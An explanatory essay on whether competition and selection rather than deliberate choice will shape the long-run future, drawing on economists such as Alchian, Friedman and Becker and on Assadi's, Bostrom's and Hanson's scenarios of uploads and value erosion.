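# Competition, Selection and Choice: Who or What Decides the Long-Run Future

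## What it means for competition to override choice

Most explanations of how the world changes are about decisions, such as a parliament passing a law, a founder starting a company or voters removing a government. Others are about survival. Where many agents compete for the same customers or territory, those that do whatever wins tend to grow, while the rest tend to shrink or copy them. After long enough, the result may have very little to do with what anyone wanted. Biologists explain the shapes of animals this way, and some economists the behaviour of firms. A few philosophers, economists and AI policy researchers disagree about whether the long-run future of civilisation will also turn out this way.

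Suppose a ferry company runs the only crossing to an island. Each passenger costs it 6 dollars, and the islanders will pay about 10 dollars before they start staying at home, so the owner has room to choose. She can charge 10 and keep the difference, charge 7 because she likes her neighbours, or charge 9 and run a night boat for hospital patients. Her choice shapes the island's ferry service for as long as she holds the route. Now suppose a wheat farm on the mainland sells grain at 200 dollars a tonne, as thousands of other farms do, and has costs of 198 dollars a tonne. The farmer may be just as generous as the ferry owner, but if he raises wages enough to add 10 dollars to the cost of a tonne, he loses 8 dollars on every tonne, runs down his savings, and eventually sells the land to a neighbour who pays the old wage. Twenty years later, the land is farmed the same way as if he had never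 raised wages.

Economists call the farm a price-taker. Kapeller and Pühringer (2010), in *The internal consistency of perfect competition*, write this assumption as ∂P/∂qᵢ = 0, meaning that the market price P does not change when a single firm changes its output qᵢ. The ferry owner fits the older picture of a powerful business in Edwards's *The Changing Dimensions of Business Power*, a seller with so much of the supply that buyers have no adequate alternative. But consumer demand limits what even a monopolist can charge, as the Austrian-school economist Murray Rothbard points out in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* (Mises Institute).

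Three terms help describe the difference between the two owners. *Competitive pressure* is the loss of resources or survival that an agent suffers for departing from what wins. The farmer loses 8 dollars a tonne and eventually the farm. *Slack* is the resources an agent can spend on aims other than survival and growth without a competitor displacing it. The ferry owner has up to 4 dollars of slack per passenger, and the farmer has at most 2 dollars per tonne. *Effective power* is how much the lasting outcome would differ if the agent decided differently. The farmer raised wages and his workers were better off for a few years, but he had no way to make the change last.

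Whole societies can have slack as well. *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview with a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the examples of bans on nuclear power or genetic engineering, and of people who have no children because they don't want any. Such choices may put a society at a competitive disadvantage, but rich societies can currently make them anyway. The economist Robin Hanson calls a period like this the "dreamtime", and it lasts only while economies grow faster than populations. Societies near subsistence have less slack, even in what they believe. A fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are will not stay wrong for long. Assadi adds the case of caribou hunters in Canada who chose their hunting grounds by divination with bones. This looks like wasted effort, but it made their movements random, so the caribou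 could not learn to avoid them. Assadi acknowledges that one well-chosen case doesn't establish that poor societies hold mostly useful beliefs. To establish that, one would need to list all their beliefs and count the useful ones.

### Elimination, anticipation and copying

The wheat farmer lost his discretion when he went out of business. This is elimination, the only way competition can remove discretion without rational agents, or even living ones. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, gives the example of Spiegelman's monster, a strand of RNA that shed the parts it no longer needed once the usual constraints on it had loosened, and then outcompeted the original strands.

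Sotala fears that, as technology loosens the constraints on human bodies and minds, people will go the same way, because "if you don't do it, then someone else will." Unlike RNA, an agent who has this thought may conform before anybody has failed, because it foresees what would happen otherwise. Karl Marx described factory owners in this position. In a passage of *Capital* reprinted in Shmoop's *Das Kapital Society and Class Quotes*, he wrote that the ruin of workers' health "does not depend on the will, either good or bad, of the individual capitalist", since free competition confronts each owner as an outside force. The one exception he allowed there is that society may force capital to take account of the worker's health.

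Agents can also copy whoever is doing well. They need to be able to see who is succeeding and imitate them, but they don't need to understand why the practice works or fear ruin. Copying can be much faster than waiting for failures. It is also less reliable, because an imitator can copy a successful firm's office furniture as easily as its cost control. Copying therefore spreads successful practices through a population only to the extent that agents copy what caused the success.

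In practice the routes mix. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, when farming peoples pressed on hunter-gatherers, the foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. This mixture makes competitive pressure hard to measure from outside. If every manager in an industry correctly anticipates the pressure and adapts to it, there may be no bankruptcies, and someone who counted bankruptcies would wrongly conclude that the managers were free to choose.

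Whichever route is at work, replacing the individuals makes little difference to what happens. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi 2016) summarises a related argument that the philosopher Satz and the political scientist Ferejohn made in 1994. They held that rational choice theory, which predicts behaviour by assuming that people pick the best available means to their ends, is most credible under scarcity, where constraints leave people little choice. Firms in a competitive industry act as if they were maximising profit, whatever their managers believe or want, and peasants on the edge of starvation act to minimise risk. An observer can predict their behaviour from their position without knowing anything about them as individuals. Protevi warns against treating such cases as a general psychology of human beings.

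### What selection requires, and how fast it works

*Selection* is change in a population that occurs because some of its types grow, survive or spread by copying more than others. It has three requirements, none of which involves intention. The first is variation, meaning that there is more than one type. The second is transmission, meaning that next year's members resemble the ones they came from, whether through genes, training, written rules or imitation. The third is that the types differ in *fitness*, the rate at which a type grows or gains copies in a given environment.

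Suppose type A grows at a steady rate gA and type B at gB. After t years each has multiplied by e^(gA·t) and e^(gB·t), so the ratio between them has changed by the quotient:

A(t) / B(t) = [A(0) / B(0)] × e^((gA − gB)t)

Only the difference between the growth rates appears in the exponent. Suppose the two types start equal, with A growing at 3% a year and B at 2%. After 100 years the ratio is e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, and B holds about 27% of the total. After 500 years the ratio is e⁵, or about 148 to 1, and B holds less than 1%. B has grown throughout, to about 22,000 times its original size, and its members may have noticed nothing wrong. A type can therefore grow for centuries and still lose nearly all its share of the total. If both types also depend on a fixed resource, such as land, B's absolute numbers must eventually fall too.

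A faster type that starts with 1% of the total, and has the same one-point advantage, needs about 460 years to reach half. The formula also assumes that the same type keeps growing faster throughout, which is a strong assumption. If A grows one point faster for fifty years and B then grows one point faster for fifty years, their ratio returns to where it started. Assadi thinks something like this is happening now, because new technology changes what is advantageous before any set of institutions has had time to take over. He accepts that choice and mimicry seem to shape the modern world more than selection does. (He counts mimicry as an alternative to selection, but on the broader definition above, copying the winners is one of the ways selection happens.) He also thinks this protection from selection may be temporary, because if technological change slows down or stops, one set of institutions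 could have time to take over.

Separate niches also stop the process. Two types that never meet, or that live on different resources, can both persist even if one grows much faster, because the slower one fills its own niche and no competitor takes it over. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands were safe from farmers until ships could reach them.

Leaky transmission, as when the heirs of an expanding dynasty lose interest in expanding it, is easier to overlook. If the growth rates are still 3% and 2%, but one in two hundred of the faster type turns into the slower type every year, two types that start equal in number stay equal. If one in a hundred turns, the faster type's share of the population shrinks despite its faster growth. Anyone who predicts that a set of values will win by growing has to explain how the growing population keeps those values.

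Whether competition has overridden choice also depends on who or what sets the growth rates. A dog breeder's work fully counts as selection under the formula, yet the breed comes out roughly as the breeder intended. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on whether AI systems will evolve the drives of wild animals, emphasizes this point. It borrows from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith the idea that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and argues that a process becomes less Darwinian as more foresight and intelligent direction go into it. Domestication meets the minimal definition of natural selection even though people direct it, so selection alone does not show that competition has overridden choice.

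### Futures that almost nobody would have chosen

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world's course must differ greatly and persistently from the one the dominant actors would have chosen before the competition began, had they been able to choose deliberately.

He excludes several cases. A compromise among the powerful counts as chosen, even if it fully satisfies none of them, so long as it is within the range of bargains they would have accepted. So does competition that somebody set up for a purpose, which means businesses can compete for customers and politicians for votes in a future that people chose. He also excludes near-term extinction. A failure to coordinate might well cause a nuclear war, but he reserves the term for uncontrolled competition that continues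 among survivors.

Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future even if only a very small group of humans had fixed the goals of AI systems that then ran civilisation without those goals changing, whether or not most people agreed. The definition also leaves open whether the outcome would be worth having, so an "evolutionary" future is not necessarily a bad one.

Assadi's definition does not fully match how he uses it. Under the paper's wording, an outcome would not count as an evolutionary future if competition happened to produce exactly what everyone would have chosen. But in the Hear This Idea interview, he says he really cares about whether anyone could have chosen, and in this case no one could have. The two readings differ only when competition produces what people prefer, so the difference matters little for the worrying cases. He is firmer that the people who come before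 the change should be the ones to judge it, since the inhabitants of almost any future will probably find their world reasonable, just as workers whom competition has shaped to love work will approve of a world full of work.

That last possibility is one of two ways he thinks the effect could last. Competition may change what the actors value, so that someone who later halts the race and chooses freely will do so with altered values. Or technology may stop advancing, so that one set of practices stays advantageous, and therefore dominant, indefinitely.

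People can also lack influence because it is diluted among many others. One voter among ten million will hardly ever change a result, but the ten million decide it together, and none of them is penalized for voting the wrong way. Dilution differs from selection in what happens if most of the people involved change their minds at once. In the election, the outcome changes and stays changed until they change their minds again. In the wheat trade, if nine farms in ten began to pay the higher wage, the price of grain would rise to cover it. The farms that kept the old wage would then earn far more on each tonne and buy land, and over the years the industry would drift back to the old wage unless a law or an enforceable agreement held the new one in place.

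The wheat farmer suffers from both dilution and competitive pressure. He has almost no effect on the price of grain because he is one seller among thousands, and he cannot keep paying the higher wage because his competitors pay less. Some writers count dilution as a benefit. Milton Friedman, in the text reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, judged economic arrangements partly by whether they concentrate or disperse power, and held that a largely free market is necessary but not sufficient for political freedom. Someone can agree with him and still worry about where a world of dispersed power would drift.

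### Where the views divide

Much of the disagreement is about how strong selection is. A gap of one percentage point in growth is decisive if it lasts five centuries, but the next invention may reverse it. Those who expect strong selection tend to think that today's slack is temporary and that growth in wealth per person must eventually end.

Another dispute is over the size of the exponent, gA − gB. If agents who care about art or kindness grow exactly as fast as agents who don't, the exponent is zero and selection doesn't work against those values. That could happen if patient agents compete as hard as anyone for now and use what they gain for the things they care about once they are safe. If caring slows their growth even slightly every year, their share of the total will keep shrinking.

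Assadi names three things that might limit competition: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack that lets each group ignore its rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word *singleton* for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, and Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism* says he thinks Earth-originating life will more likely than not end up with one. Assadi is less sure, and notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

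Finally, people who agree on everything so far can disagree about whether the result would be bad. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, uses the term *value erosion* for the lasting loss of what is valuable through competition. Assadi points out that fitness and moral desirability are different properties and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. He also grants that evolutionary processes largely produced the present world, which has many good things in it. He finds that writers who have tried to imagine an evolutionary future disagree about how good or bad it would be to live in, and he leaves the question open.

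## Why economists explain some outcomes by survival instead of intention

An economist who wants to predict how the wheat farmer's land will be worked in twenty years doesn't need to interview the farmer. The reasoning behind this goes back to evidence about businessmen that conflicted with economic theory. In the theory, a firm compares the revenue from one more unit of output with the cost of making it. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued that real businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. If so, it is not obvious why anyone should trust predictions that assume businessmen make the comparison. Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, places the most famous evolutionary argument in economics at the tail end of the controversy that followed.

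Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), answered that economists' predictions do not depend on firms calculating how to maximise profit. He conceded more than the critics had asked for by accepting that, when profits are uncertain, a manager cannot choose between plans just by aiming to maximise profit. Suppose one plan earns more on average but may end in a heavy loss, while another earns a little less and is nearly safe. She can prefer one of them, but each has a range of possible profits, only one of which will happen, so there is no single profit figure for her to maximise. Firms still end up with an actual profit or loss, and those that make a profit continue while those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning led them there.

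Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later, without knowing anything about the drivers. If the gasoline then moves to another road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed course. The survivors may look as if they had adapted to their environment, but they only happened to be on the road with gasoline.

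He used the same reasoning against survey evidence. Suppose wages rise and every businessman tells an interviewer that he won't change the size of his workforce. Even if they are all telling the truth, firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm comes to use less labour, as the theory predicts.

A firm's survival depends on how it compares with its actual competitors, so it can be wasteful if they are too. The fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf, and as Alchian put it, "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits." If the wheat farmer's neighbours all wasted 10 dollars on every tonne, he could pay his higher wage and keep his land, at least until somebody less wasteful arrived.

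Luck also produces survivors. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs are still playing after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is poor evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out and what risks they took.

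Alchian accepted that people think, and he added imitation and trial and error back into his account. He suggested that customary mark-ups, like those of Hall and Hitch's businessmen, are rules copied from successful firms. Copying errors even help, because they sometimes lead an imitator to something better. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection.

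### Acting as if they maximised profit

Alchian claimed only that the better of the practices *actually tried* would spread. He thought economists might be going too far if they assumed that firms would end up with the best possible practice. A firm may have to do worse for a while before it can do better, just as a nearsighted grasshopper at the top of one rock may have to climb down before it can reach the top of the whole mound.

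In 1951 Stephen Enke went further than Alchian, arguing that if competition is intense and lasts long enough, only firms that have come close to the best policy, by luck or by skill, will earn enough to survive. Economists can then predict the industry's behaviour as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit. Enke did not extend this argument to isolated monopolies.

Milton Friedman broadened the claim in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that the leaves on a tree grow as if each were seeking as much sunlight as it could get, and that a businessman who falls far short of maximising profit will probably not stay in business for long. He concluded that economists may accept the hypothesis of profit maximisation largely because it sums up the conditions for survival. He also held that they should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions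 are realistic.

The "as if" claim is much stronger than Alchian's. Suppose wheat farms have costs of 205, 202 and 198 dollars a tonne, and an untried method would reduce costs to 190. Alchian's argument predicts that the farms with costs of 198 will take over. The "as if" claim predicts that costs will fall to 190, which requires someone to discover the new method and the other farmers to copy it or lose their land to someone who uses it.

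Many economic models rest on the stronger claim. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with a passage from Alchian, then notes that most models assume firms fully know their technology and prices and investors have correct beliefs. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) credits Alchian with arguing both that firms cannot maximise profit and that economists can model them as though they did. *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium* (Murray, 2024) applies this position to land. Murray argues that it doesn't matter whether a developer wants to wait before building, because the market will select patient owners anyway, and a model of one rational owner can stand in for a crowd of irrational ones.

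### Orderly demand from disorderly buyers

The argument so far covers only sellers. A household that buys the wrong jam does not go out of business, so nothing removes careless shoppers the way losses remove careless farms. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker reached a similar conclusion about households by relying on their limited budgets instead of the threat of bankruptcy.

Suppose each buyer has $100 to spend on two goods and picks at random from the combinations that use up exactly that amount. If the first good costs $1 a unit, each buyer can buy from 0 to 100 units of it, and the average across many buyers is 50. If the price rises to $2, the most anyone can buy is 50 units, and the average falls to 25. Average purchases fall when the price rises, just as they would if everyone had chosen carefully, even though the buyers chose at random.

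Peck (2006) shows that the choices need not even be evenly spread. Average purchases are

x̄ = αI / p

where x̄ is the average quantity that buyers take, I is each buyer's income, p is the price, and α is the share of income that buyers spend on the good on average. In Becker's case α is one half. If buyers spent 30% on average, their purchases would fall from 30 to 15, and it makes no difference how widely individuals differ around that average. The resulting demand is the same as that of a perfectly rational consumer who likes to devote a fixed share of her income to each good. The formula does assume that the share stays put when the price changes. If people respond to dearer heating oil by spending more of their income on it, purchases fall by less than the formula predicts.

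Part of the fall from 50 to 25 happens because a higher price makes buyers poorer. Becker removed this effect by giving them enough extra income to afford the old average of 50 of each good, which costs 150 at the new prices. Random buyers now take between 0 and 75 units of the first good, with an average of 37.5, so purchases still fall. He also considered buyers who stick to their habits whenever they can. Their total purchases fall too, because those who used to take more than 75 units can no longer afford to, even if they buy nothing else, and no one has to buy more.

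The economist Israel Kirzner objected that this explains how buyers respond to a price, but not where the price comes from. He argued that prices move towards the right level only because people notice that their plans have failed and make better ones. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder gave a partial reply, using computer traders that made random offers and could not learn. As long as these traders had to stay within a budget constraint, their prices came close within a few rounds to those that human traders reached in the same kind of auction. The rules of the auction had therefore produced much of the price adjustment that Kirzner thought required purposeful people.

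In the passage that Murray reprints, Becker grants that the evidence for treating households "as if" they were rational equally supports treating them "as if" they were irrational. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro's *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011) reviews six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and concludes that the "as if" defence of rational choice is weak. That seems right to me about the psychology, but it doesn't undermine Becker's main point, because an outcome that both hypotheses predict doesn't depend on which of them is true.

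### How discretion shrinks as rivals multiply

Most firms are neither price-takers like the wheat farm nor monopolists like the ferry. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot worked out the cases in between in 1838. Suppose that N identical firms sell the same good, and each chooses how much to produce while taking the others' output as given. The margin they end up with is

(P − c) / P = 1 / (Nε)

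Here P is the price, c is the cost of producing one more unit, N is the number of firms, and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%.

The formula comes from a trade-off each firm faces. If a firm raises its output by 1%, it earns P − c on each extra unit. Because it supplies one Nth of the market, total output rises by 1/N of a percent and the price falls by 1/(Nε) of a percent, which slightly reduces what the firm earns on every unit it sells. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which happens at the margin above.

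With ε = 2, the margin is 25% of the price with two firms, 5% with ten and 0.5% with a hundred. If each unit costs 6 dollars to make, the price is 8 dollars with two firms, about 6.32 with ten and about 6.03 with a hundred. An owner who wants to spend some of her margin on better wages or cleaner chimneys therefore has 2 dollars a unit when there are two firms and about 3 cents when there are a hundred, and she has to cover her overheads from that too. The number of firms is only a rough guide to the margin, however. Two firms that collude can keep the monopoly margin of 50%, while two that undercut each other on identical goods may end up with none.

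In 1972, the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis called a situation "single-exit" if it leaves an agent only one viable course of action, and "multiple-exit" if it leaves several. If a room with one door is on fire, we can predict that the people inside will head for the door without knowing anything about their personalities. A firm under perfect competition is in much the same position. A firm with two large rivals can cut its price, match theirs, advertise or wait, and we can't predict which it will do without knowing something about how its managers think. Latsis objected that economists had applied a method suited to the first kind of firm to the second.

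Satz and Ferejohn argued in 1994 that rational choice theory explains best where people have the least choice. They wanted to defend the theory against psychologists, who had shown that people settle for what is good enough and sometimes make inconsistent choices. In Protevi's summary, they reply that the theory's successes never depended on psychology. It predicts the behavior of political parties much better than that of individual voters because parties face competition. A party that ignores what wins votes loses office, whereas a voter loses nothing by having odd reasons. Satz and Ferejohn accept that beliefs and desires are real, and they require an explanation of this kind to fit at least one plausible account of what individuals do, but not any particular one.

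### Winter's objection: winners have to repeat themselves

Alchian's travellers all keep to the road they first picked. The economist Sidney Winter pointed out, in work that began in the 1960s, how much depends on assumptions like this one. Suppose a thousand bakeries toss a coin every January to choose between two recipes, one more profitable than the other. The bakeries that get the better recipe grow during the year, but the next January they toss again, and about half of them switch to the worse one. The better recipe is then no more common among bakeries than before. Selection among firms cannot spread a recipe unless the recipe carries over from one year to the next.

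Profit also has to lead to growth. An owner may reinvest her profits, or they may attract outside investors, but she may also spend them on herself. If her firm doesn't grow, other firms could still copy it, but that is hard when even the successful firm doesn't know why it succeeded.

Competition tests even stable habits only under conditions that have occurred. A farm's rule for how much to plant may be excellent at 200 dollars a tonne and terrible at 150, but if the price has never been 150, no farm has failed because of that flaw. This is a problem for Friedman's version in particular, because economists mostly use the assumption of profit maximisation to predict what firms will do when something new happens, such as a tax.

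Winter's later work contains the best reply. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), he and Richard Nelson argued that firms do have stable habits, which they called routines, such as hiring rules, production methods and ways of setting prices. A restaurant chain that opens its hundredth branch with the manual from the first is copying itself quite faithfully. Selection can therefore still explain outcomes, but this supports only Alchian's claim that the better of the existing practices will spread, and the best possible practice may not be among them.

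### Schaffer's objection: survivors may win by doing harm

Winter doubted that selection would lead to profit maximisation. Mark Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989), showed that even when selection works well, it may favour firms that do not maximise profit. A firm with market power can give up some of its own profit in a way that costs its rivals more. This "spiteful" behaviour reduces the rivals' chances of survival by more than it reduces the firm's own.

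Suppose two firms each earn a profit per unit, in dollars, of 120 minus their combined output. If each maximises its own profit taking the other's output as given, as in Cournot's model, each makes 40 units and earns 40 dollars on each, or 1,600 in total. If one firm raises its output to 60, the profit per unit drops to 20 dollars, so that firm earns 1,200 and its rival 800. Both are worse off, but if investors back whichever firm does better, or a bad year bankrupts the less profitable one, the firm that stopped maximising its profit survives. If the rival also raises its output to 60, profits fall to zero, and neither firm can then get ahead of the other by changing its output.

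Defenders of Friedman can reply that this requires market power. A single wheat farm cannot hurt thousands of others by growing more wheat. They can also point out that the spiteful firms in the example end up selling at cost, as they would under perfect competition. A model of the industry may therefore be accurate even though its model of the firm is wrong. In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved a general result of this kind for firms that copy whichever output earned the most.

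The second reply works only when the harm takes the form of low prices. A firm can also hurt its rivals by sabotage, or by lobbying for rules that cost rivals more than they cost the firm, and then buyers gain nothing. Fresh Economic Thinking's *How evolution opens the black box of market competition* describes a breeding experiment in which William Muir selected the hens that laid the most eggs. These turned out to be the hens that suppressed their neighbours' laying. After six generations, the birds plucked and killed each other, and egg production had plummeted. When he instead selected the most productive cages of nine hens, production rose by 160% within a few generations.

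Competition between whole firms may resemble selection between cages. In a numerical example from Fresh Economic Thinking, four firms employ twenty people each. Of these 80 people, 50 cooperate and 30 undermine their colleagues. Underminers earn more than cooperators within a mixed firm, but the firm with the most underminers fails first. The fully cooperative firm expands into its place, which raises the number of cooperators to 65, and then to 75 after another failure. The example leaves out the possibility that underminers multiply inside the surviving firms, which would reverse the result if they spread faster than bad firms fail.

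### Who gains the power that producers lose

If competition takes discretion away from producers, that discretion may pass to buyers, since a firm survives only by making what people will pay for. Buyers certainly keep more freedom than firms do. *Irrationality proofness* (2013) formalizes the folk wisdom that competitive markets eliminate inefficient production but not error-prone households. This asymmetry also matters for Becker's theory of employers who discriminate. Markets eliminate inefficient production, however, only if the rational firms can, between them, produce whatever the irrational ones can.

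In Peck's formula, purchases fall when the price rises because buyers' budgets are limited, but the level of purchases depends on α, the share of their money that people spend on the good. If that share drops from 50% to 30%, average purchases at a price of 1 drop from 50 to 30, and some producers will have to close. Buyers as a group can therefore reshape an industry in a way that no single producer can. Each buyer has almost no influence, though richer buyers have more. The wheat farmer's labourers get their higher wage only if the people who buy bread are willing to pay for it and can tell which flour came from his farm.

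It is also unclear how far this power serves what buyers want. Becker wrote that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", but Sundstrom (2014) warns against reading too much into this. Purchases respond to prices as the theory predicts, but that does not make the outcome efficient. Economists also infer how well off people are from what they buy. Cosma Shalizi, in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018), draws the harsher conclusion that this inference fails if people choosing at random would have produced the same demand curve.

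Shalizi thinks the important decisions are the ones that set the conditions for survival. Consumers cannot spend more than their budgets and firms cannot make losses forever, but these constraints come from the institutions of capitalism, and different institutions would give different results. A government that covers a firm's losses every year changes what the firm must do to survive, and gives its managers reason to pay more attention to officials than to customers. In Alchian's example, whoever can move the gasoline to another road has more influence over the traffic than all the drivers together, without persuading any of them. Similarly, Muir got hens that killed each other when he selected them by each bird's egg production, and peaceful hens when he selected them by the whole cage's.

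So a legislature can raise farm wages even though the wheat farmer could not, because a law that makes every farm pay the higher wage raises his competitors' costs along with his own. Protevi worries that people who admire the theory may treat behaviour that doesn't maximise anything as a fault, and use this kind of power to redesign institutions until nobody can sustain that behaviour.

Often, however, nobody sets the criterion. Alchian attributed it to a largely impersonal market system, and in that case the discretion that producers lose may not pass to anyone. Those who do set the criterion may also have competitors. If foreign farms that pay the old wage can sell grain in the same market, domestic farms will close unless the legislature that raised wages keeps the foreign grain out, persuades other governments to raise wages too, or abandons the increase. The political scientist Kenneth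 Waltz thought that states in general are in a similar position because they have no government above them.

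## The case that unchecked competition removes what people value

A wheat farm that wastes fuel and a wheat farm that pays generous wages fail for the same reason: each bears a cost that its competitors don't. Few people mind when competition removes the waste. But much of what people care about also costs something, and some philosophers and economists fear that, given long enough, competition would remove most of that too. Their argument has four premises:

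1. New kinds of agents will keep appearing, whether people, organisations, copied minds or AI systems, and some will have *power-maximizing values*, meaning that they treat growth and resources as ends in themselves.
2. Some of what people value, such as leisure, art, friendship or even consciousness, uses up resources that those agents will put into growth.
3. The competition will last long enough, under steady enough conditions, for this difference to decide who prevails.
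4. Nobody will stop the competition or change what wins it.

If all four are true, agents who hold on to what people value will die out, conform, or end up with a negligible share of the world's resources.

Bostrom (2004) gives the fullest version of this case in *The Future of Human Evolution*, but he claims only that unchecked competition could remove what people value. He sees no strong reason for or against thinking that it will do so by default. He argues against the view that evolution will go on improving things because it has led from mindless organisms to creatures with language and reason. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the others and see a long history of success. Hanson, by contrast, makes predictions, but most of them hold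 only if nobody regulates reproduction and expansion on a very large scale.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the first scenario, people can *upload* their minds. A machine slices and scans a frozen brain, and a computer runs a model of its neurons and their connections, so that the person continues as software and can make copies of herself. Neuroscientists later learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. An upload who needs to do her accounts can rent an arithmetic module. Before long she also rents a language module, and an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs. Uploads who insist on doing their own arithmetic pay more for the same result, so over time they lose ground to those who rent. Assadi compares the loss of such abilities to whales' loss of their feet.

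Unchecked competition could end in an economy far more intricate than ours in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom worries that such an economy would have enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a conscious mind runs on neurons or silicon.

Nobody knows whether minds could be split into modules so easily. Bostrom grants that an arithmetic module might work well only with the language module it developed alongside, in which case whole minds of roughly human size could remain the most efficient. He also points to Ronald Coase's 1937 work on why firms exist. A firm could buy every task on the market, but finding, instructing and checking suppliers costs money, so it does many things itself. An upload might keep its abilities together for the same reason. Even if it didn't,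 the modules or the systems they form might be conscious. Bostrom shows only that consciousness isn't guaranteed to be useful to a competitor.

In his other scenario, everyone stays conscious but does nothing except work. Humans enjoy jokes, love, dancing, sport and conversation because enjoying them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help our successors. The fittest worker of the future might spend its whole existence on drab, repetitive labour, "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure."

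One reply is that evolution has not eliminated art and play so far, and that they might survive among advanced minds as signals. Biologists explain peacocks' tails and human parties this way. A lavish display is hard to fake, so it reliably shows others that the animal is healthy or the host is rich. Bostrom doubts that we can rely on this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. They might also have more efficient ways to prove what they are, just as a bank relies on a borrower's financial statements more than on his watch. And signalling might preserve some kinds of extravagance without preserving anything that we would miss. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

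### Why the present may be a poor guide

Bostrom argues that present-day humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that our inclinations do not maximise our number of descendants under present conditions. This is his reply to the objection that competition does not seem to be making life joyless in rich countries today. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but hardly anyone does, and many couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. If technology and society froze in their present state, Bostrom expects that our descendants would come to want more children, or to dislike birth control, because people with those inclinations would leave more offspring.

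Cultural selection might raise birth rates much sooner than genetic selection. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control, whose women averaged nine children each in a 1953 study. Suppose a group of 10,000 kept that up for ten generations while everyone else had two children per woman. If all the children survived and stayed, the group would multiply 4.5 times per generation and end up with about 34 billion members. To keep it from growing, seven of every nine children would have to leave. But the argument depends on the difference in birth rates lasting for centuries, and one study from the 1950s can't show that it will.

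Population matters because average income can only rise while total income grows faster than the number of people:

growth of average income ≈ growth of total income − growth of population

For the last two centuries the economy has grown faster than the population, partly because humans take nine months to produce a child and well over a decade to raise one. Uploads would have no such delay, because a copy is an adult from its first moment. Bostrom thinks an upload population could double within days. Suppose uploads start out earning a hundred times what it costs to run them, and their number doubles every week while the economy doubles every month. Their average income would fall to the cost of running them in just under nine weeks. A welfare programme that promised every copy a minimum income would go bankrupt. Settling other planets wouldn't help for long, because even if settlers travelled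 at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow only with the cube of time, while the number of copies would grow exponentially if copying were unrestricted.

Hanson has written a book about such a society, whose members he calls "ems", short for emulations. As long as an em accountant earns more than her hardware and energy cost, some accountant can gain by making another copy of herself. Each copy competes for the same sort of work and lowers the wage a little, until it barely covers those costs. Even if most accountants refuse to copy themselves, wages still fall, because the copies of the few who agree will soon do nearly all the accounting. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to em jobs, and to work hard for at least half their waking hours.

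But Hanson's ems are much better off than Bostrom's workers. They remain conscious, have friends and lovers, and relax in splendid virtual worlds. Hanson thinks most of them would consider it good to be an em. If so, wages near subsistence would remove nearly all of an em's slack but not everything that people value. Hanson offers the details as educated and often weak guesses. They also depend on his guess that brain emulations will be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale, which now looks doubtful because AI systems trained on data have advanced much faster than brain scanning. The argument about wages still applies to any worker that its owner can copy for less than the copy would earn.

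Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* (2009) extends the point to all of history. If income doubled only once a century, it would double 10,000 times in a million years, growing by a factor of about 10^3,000. Our galaxy has about 10^70 atoms. Better designs can get more value out of each atom, but hardly 10^2,930 times more, so income growth must eventually almost stop. Meanwhile, groups like the Hutterites will keep growing, and Hanson concludes that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, as nearly all humans did until a few centuries ago. Our own era, which he calls the dreamtime, is an exception because wealth protects people from the consequences of false beliefs and of values that lower their fitness.

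Hanson calls both "delusions", which is misleading. A couple who prefer one child and a garden to nine children are not mistaken about anything, even if their preference will be rare in a thousand years. Hanson adds that people living at subsistence will be "basically happy", so he does not see this future as the nightmare Bostrom fears.

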